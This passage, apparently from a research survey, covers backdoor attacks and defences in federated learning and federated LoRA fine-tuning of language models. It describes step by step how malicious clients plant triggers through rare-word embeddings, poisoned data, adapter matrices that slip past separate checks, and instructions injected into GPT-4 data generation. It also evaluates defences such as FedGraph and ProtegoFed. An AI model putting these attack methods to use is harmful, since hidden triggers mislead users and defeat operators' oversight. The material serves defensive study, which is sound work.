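| MULTIKD, even | Subgraph | 31.7 → 8.6 | 61.9 → 69.7 |
| MULTIKD, even | UGBA | 89.1 → 3.1 | 64.2 → 69.0 |
| MULTIKD, even | Motif | 67.9 → 6.3 | 61.7 → 70.0 |
| MULTIKD, even | Opt-GDBA | 80.1 → 0.1 | 70.4 → 69.4 |
| MULTIKD, even | Average of these four | 67.2 → 4.5 | 64.6 → 69.5 |
| MULTIKD, non-IID | UGBA | 66.5 → 1.0 | 65.7 → 59.5 |
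| MULTIKD, non-IID | Opt-GDBA | 70.9 → 0.5 | 64.9 → 60.0 |
| Fed-NAD, even | Poisoned data | 99.7 → 24.0 | 89.3 → 88.0 |
| Fed-NAD, even | Neurotoxin | 99.7 → 27.1 | 90.2 → 89.1 |
| Fed-NAD, non-IID | Poisoned data | 98.3 → 74.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 |
| Fed-NAD, non-IID | Neurotoxin | 97.9 → 58.2 | 96.9 → 96.6 |

MULTIKD nearly removed most of the backdoors, although attack success exceeded the paper's claimed 8% limit in a few results. With non-IID data, it also lowered accuracy by about 5 to 6 points. Unlike BackWeak, none of the four attacks tested was designed to survive distillation.

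Fed-NAD is much weaker with non-IID data. With poisoned data, the attack still succeeds 74.0% of the time, only 3 points less than with a simple limit on update size. This is probably because a client with few examples of some classes trains a poor teacher. One advantage of Fed-NAD over RKD and MULTIKD is that it doesn't require access to each client's model. Its clients repair only the combined model, so in principle it could work with secure aggregation.

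### Can the shared data be trusted?

An attacker who can add inputs to the shared data may not need to send false predictions. The attack in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* needs only perturbed images and a clean teacher, and in federated distillation the honest clients' models would serve as that teacher. If the perturbations caused most of these models to predict the attacker's chosen label, averaging the predictions would give no protection.

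The attack would be easier in the version that Roux and colleagues studied, because the server sends its model to the clients and a malicious client can use it to compute the perturbations. In FedMD, participants keep their models private, so the attacker would have to rely on perturbations made for its own model also fooling the others. Picking the shared inputs at random doesn't keep the attacker's inputs out. If an attacker had supplied 1% of FedMD's public dataset, the 5,000 inputs picked in each round would include an average of 50 from the attacker.

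The server could collect the data itself, but operators often choose federated learning because they can't collect suitable data. RKD needs unlabelled data amounting to 16% of the training set. MULTIKD needs less, but its examples must be correctly labelled. In the experiments, these examples came from the test set, so they matched the test conditions unusually well. Fed-NAD needs no shared data because honest clients use their own.

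An operator without suitable data might generate the shared inputs instead. This carries its own risk if clients' models help generate them. Hong and colleagues found that searching for images on which teacher and student disagree can recreate a trigger that nobody supplied.

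## Federated fine-tuning of language models

Clients can avoid sending all the weights of a large model by exchanging predictions. Organisations that fine-tune a language model together usually leave the model's own weights unchanged and instead exchange a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Hospitals could use this method to teach a general model to answer clinical questions without pooling their patients' records.

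### Training a shared adapter

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 4, the two thin matrices together hold only 0.2% as many numbers as $W$. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, used rank 32 with a Llama 2 model of 6.7 billion weights, which gave an adapter of 16.8 million weights. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

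*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes the usual procedure, federated averaging applied to the adapter alone. The server gives every client the pretrained model at the start, and then the server and clients exchange only adapters.

A malicious client can therefore change only the adapter, and a low rank limits what the adapter can learn. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studies a malicious server, reports that planting a backdoor was noticeably harder at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with all weights trainable. But a simple backdoor needs so little capacity that Zhao, Hu and Liu planted one at rank 4.

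Adapters also complicate inspection, because many servers check and average $A$ and $B$ separately, although only their product changes the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One honest client sends $A=1$ and $B=-1$, and another sends $A=-1$ and $B=1$, so both would lower the weight by 1. An attacker who sends $A=1$ and $B=1$ would raise it by 1, yet neither number looks unusual. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu et al., 2026) exploited these separate checks to make models give worse or biased answers, though without a trigger. A server that receives individual adapters can check their products instead. Under secure aggregation, it would receive only the sums of the $A$ and $B$ matrices, from which it can't recover any client's product.

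A backdoor can enter a federated fine-tuning system through a client, the data that clients collect, or the foundation model, which is the large general model that clients fine-tune.

| Source of the backdoor | What the attacker controls | Effect on client updates |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its own data, training and adapter | A few updates carry the backdoor |
| Poisoned data on honest clients | Some training examples | Many honest updates may carry it |
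| Compromised foundation model | The starting weights or the shared data | Updates can look normal, because every client starts with the backdoor |

### Malicious clients

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, attacked systems that shared whole models. They used the embeddings of rare words, the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model. Honest clients' texts hardly ever contain strings such as "cf" or "mn", so honest training leaves these embeddings almost unchanged.

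1. The malicious client trains normally on its own data.
2. It inserts the trigger words into its texts and gives these texts the target label.
3. It trains on them, changing only the trigger words' embeddings.
4. It averages the gradients from its own model and an earlier global model, so that the trigger keeps working as the other weights change.

Yoo and Kwak fine-tuned DistilBERT, a text classifier with about 66 million weights, across 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. When 1% of clients were malicious, the trigger made the model assign news posts to the attacker's chosen topic 87% to 98% of the time. When the model classified the sentiment of film reviews, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 0.1% of clients malicious. Yoo and Kwak simulated that share by having an attacker take part once every 100 rounds, or about twice in the whole run.

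Limiting the size of updates without hurting clean accuracy barely reduced the attack's final success rate, because the attack changes so few weights. Taking the median of each weight across clients worked much better, since most clients' updates to the trigger embeddings were close to zero. Model replacement failed in these tests, disrupting both the main task and the backdoor. The embedding attack wouldn't work against an ordinary LoRA system, where the embeddings are frozen and the server accepts only adapters.

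With adapters, attackers have mostly gone back to poisoning their own data. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, taken from public safety datasets or generated by a language model. The attack lowered the shared model's safety rate by as much as 70%, and six existing defences recovered at most 4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues think the defences failed because honest clients also train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, which makes their updates look like the malicious ones.

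This attack has no trigger, so a routine safety test would reveal it. The server can then repair the finished model by fine-tuning it briefly on harmful requests with safe answers, mixed with ordinary instructions. This improved safety by up to 69 points. The repair should also work under secure aggregation, because the server needs only the combined model. But the repair might not remove a backdoor that has a trigger, because the repair data wouldn't contain that trigger.

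Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on models with about 7 billion weights. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The attackers' updates were unusually similar to one another, while honest updates varied with the clients' data. FoolsGold and FedGraph, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, both rely on this difference but use it in different ways.

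1. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8.
2. For each client, it counts the links, measures how close the client is to all the others, and measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others.
3. It clusters the clients by these three numbers and looks for a group containing more than half of them.
4. It gives the clients outside that group zero weight.

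The table shows results for Llama 2 with a backdoor that made its answers negative in tone. Each range gives percentages across the five triggers. FreqFed is an earlier filter that clusters updates by their frequency patterns.

| Defence | Attack success | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44–92 | – | – |
| FLAME | 49–88 | 8–31 | 40–61 |
| FreqFed | 53–94 | 1–45 | 42–62 |
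| FedGraph | 0 | 93–100 | 0–5 |

On average, FLAME and FreqFed flagged a larger share of honest clients than of attackers. A filter that selects the tightest group can easily misclassify four near-identical attackers as the normal clients.

FedGraph's results warrant caution for two reasons. Several of the attacks hardly depended on their triggers. Under plain averaging, Llama 2 answered 43% to 57% of harmful requests with a trigger and 40% to 47% without one, so the training had mainly weakened its refusals overall. The models may also have been close to useless. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens equal probability would score 32,000. Chen and colleagues report about 256,000 for plain averaging and 353 for FedGraph. Either the training failed badly or the measurement is wrong, so these scores don't show that FedGraph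 preserves a working model.

FedGraph also depends on malicious updates resembling each other. With only one attacker, there is no such similarity, and several attackers could reduce it by using different data or triggers.

### Honest clients with poisoned data

A client that follows the protocol can still send a backdoored update if its training data has been poisoned. Companies often train on user conversations, crowdsourced examples and public datasets, so an attacker can contribute a small amount of poisoned data without needing to compromise any client.

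Zhao, Hu and Liu tested a backdoor attack on federated fine-tuning with ten honest clients and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or rare strings. The attack succeeded 93% to 99.5% of the time when 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, and more than 70% of the time when 2% was poisoned.

Averaging does not shrink a change that every client makes. If one client in ten raises a parameter by 0.03, the average rises by 0.003, but if all ten do, the average rises by 0.03. Zhao, Hu and Liu poisoned 10% of the examples on each affected client and varied the number of affected clients. The attack's success rate was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four.

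Krum and FreqFed kept attack success near zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed once most did. Even when these filters work, they discard a poisoned client's entire update, although nine tenths of its examples may be clean.

### ProtegoFed

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *ProtegoFed*, a defence that removes poisoned examples instead of rejecting clients. They assume that the attacker only supplies data, and that the server and all clients are honest and want to clean their datasets. Most data across the federation must be clean, but poisoned examples may outnumber clean ones on some clients.

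Zhao and colleagues propose a defence that runs once, before training, and uses the gradient of each training example, which shows how that example would change the model. Many different triggered prompts lead to the same target answer, and earlier research suggests that networks learn such a simple rule faster than ordinary question answering. The researchers look for this difference in the gradients' frequencies, using the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves.

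1. Each client computes every example's gradient for one $B$ matrix in the model's last layer, and applies the transform.
2. It compresses each result to two numbers and groups the examples with two clustering algorithms, keeping the clearer grouping. If neither finds clear groups, it treats all its data as clean.
3. It sends the server the average of its largest group, calculated before compression.
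4. The server clusters these averages, takes the largest group and returns its average to every client as a reference point.
5. Each client adds the reference point to its own examples and clusters them again.
6. It trains only on the examples that fall in the same group as the reference point.

The exchange with the server helps clients whose data are mostly poisoned. Alone, these clients would treat the poisoned group as normal because it is the largest. In one test, 40% of clients had 10% poisoned data. The other 60% had 70% poisoned data and were split equally between two attackers with different triggers and targets. Clients working alone found 11% of the poisoned examples, while the full method found 99%. The difference between the attackers probably helped, because it let the mostly clean clients form the largest group on the server. If a single attacker had dominated 60% of clients,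 that attacker's data might have become the reference point for what is normal.

The choice of matrix matters too. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix $W$, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G.$$

Since $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero initially and contains no information about the example. This may explain why the method found all the poisoned examples with $B$ but only 37% with $A$. The reported scores imply that about 8% of the examples it flagged using $A$ were poisoned, no better than picking at random from data that is 10% poisoned.

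The main experiments had 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data, and covered four question-answering datasets and four triggers. The backdoor added a sentence that told the user to click a malicious link. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples. It reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. FreqFed left attack success above 90% in 13 combinations, the same number as plain averaging. The filtering took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

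Zhao and colleagues also tried to disguise the poisoned examples by giving one trigger four different target answers. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of them, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. The test is therefore little evidence of how well ProtegoFed detects a disguised backdoor that works. A trigger that makes the model give a different harmful answer to each request might be harder to detect, because its examples have no common answer.

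ProtegoFed is not sufficient on its own if some clients are malicious, since they can skip the filtering. When 40% of clients did so and sent false averages, the honest clients still found over 99% of their own poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed reduced the success rate to zero. FreqFed had failed alone because, without ProtegoFed's filtering, the honest clients' data also contained poisoned examples. Using both defenses rules out secure aggregation, because FreqFed inspects individual updates.

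### A compromised foundation model

Clients may also start with a backdoor that none of them introduced. The server might download a model whose publisher planted one, just as a developer might choose a backdoored teacher for distillation. The server might also use a foundation model to generate shared training data, and an attacker might interfere with the generation.

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, tested an attack on the generated data. Their server used GPT-4 to generate news texts and DALL-E to generate images, with 10,000 examples per dataset. The attacker inserted instructions into the server's requests so that a fifth of the examples in each class except the target class carried a trigger and the target label. The attacker didn't change the foundation model's weights or take part in the federated training.

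The server trained a small classifier on the generated data and sent the classifier to the clients. After each round of client training, the server averaged the clients' models and used the same data to distil their predictions into the averaged model. The poisoned data therefore affected both the starting model and every later round.

With 100 clients and CIFAR-10 images, the new attack succeeded 94% to 96% of the time when all clients used the same model design. An ordinary attack by a malicious client, even with a scaled update, succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time, about the same as with no attack. On news texts with ten clients, the new attack succeeded 71% to 79% of the time.

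Filters that look for unusual clients miss this attack because they compare only the clients' updates. If every client receives the same backdoored model and trains it on clean data, the backdoor is already in the starting weights, so no client's update stands out. On news texts, attack success was still 64% to 76% with Krum, one such filter. Pruning, which removes neurons that clean data hardly activate, did better because it works on the finished model, but attack success was still 38% to 71%.

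The backdoor persisted because the attack used poisoned data repeatedly. When Li and colleagues poisoned only the starting model's data, attack success on CIFAR-10 gradually fell to about 10%. When they poisoned only the distillation data, it took 40 rounds to reach 80%. The backdoor may fade less with LoRA, because clients train an adapter and never change the foundation model's weights. The adapter would have to counteract the backdoor, and honest clients' data, which lack the trigger, provide little training signal for that.

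An operator is more likely to catch this attack before training than during it. The server holds all the generated data, and the attack became effective only when the poisoned share exceeded about 10%. Someone who read a few dozen examples would probably notice a repeated patch or sentence. A backdoor in downloaded weights is much harder to find because there may be no poisoned examples to inspect.

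### How large were the models?

Most of the adapter experiments used models with about 7 billion weights. Dong and colleagues used models with up to 33 billion, and Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed on models from 1 billion to 70 billion, though on only one dataset. In the study by Li and colleagues, the compromised foundation models were large commercial systems, but the clients trained DistilBERT and ResNet-18, which each have fewer than 100 million weights.

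The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their models' sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, almost ten times as many as the largest model in these experiments and about 100 times as many as most of them. Size alone may not protect a model, since Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor models of very different sizes. But they trained whole models in one place, and nobody has shown whether the same holds for adapters that many clients train together.
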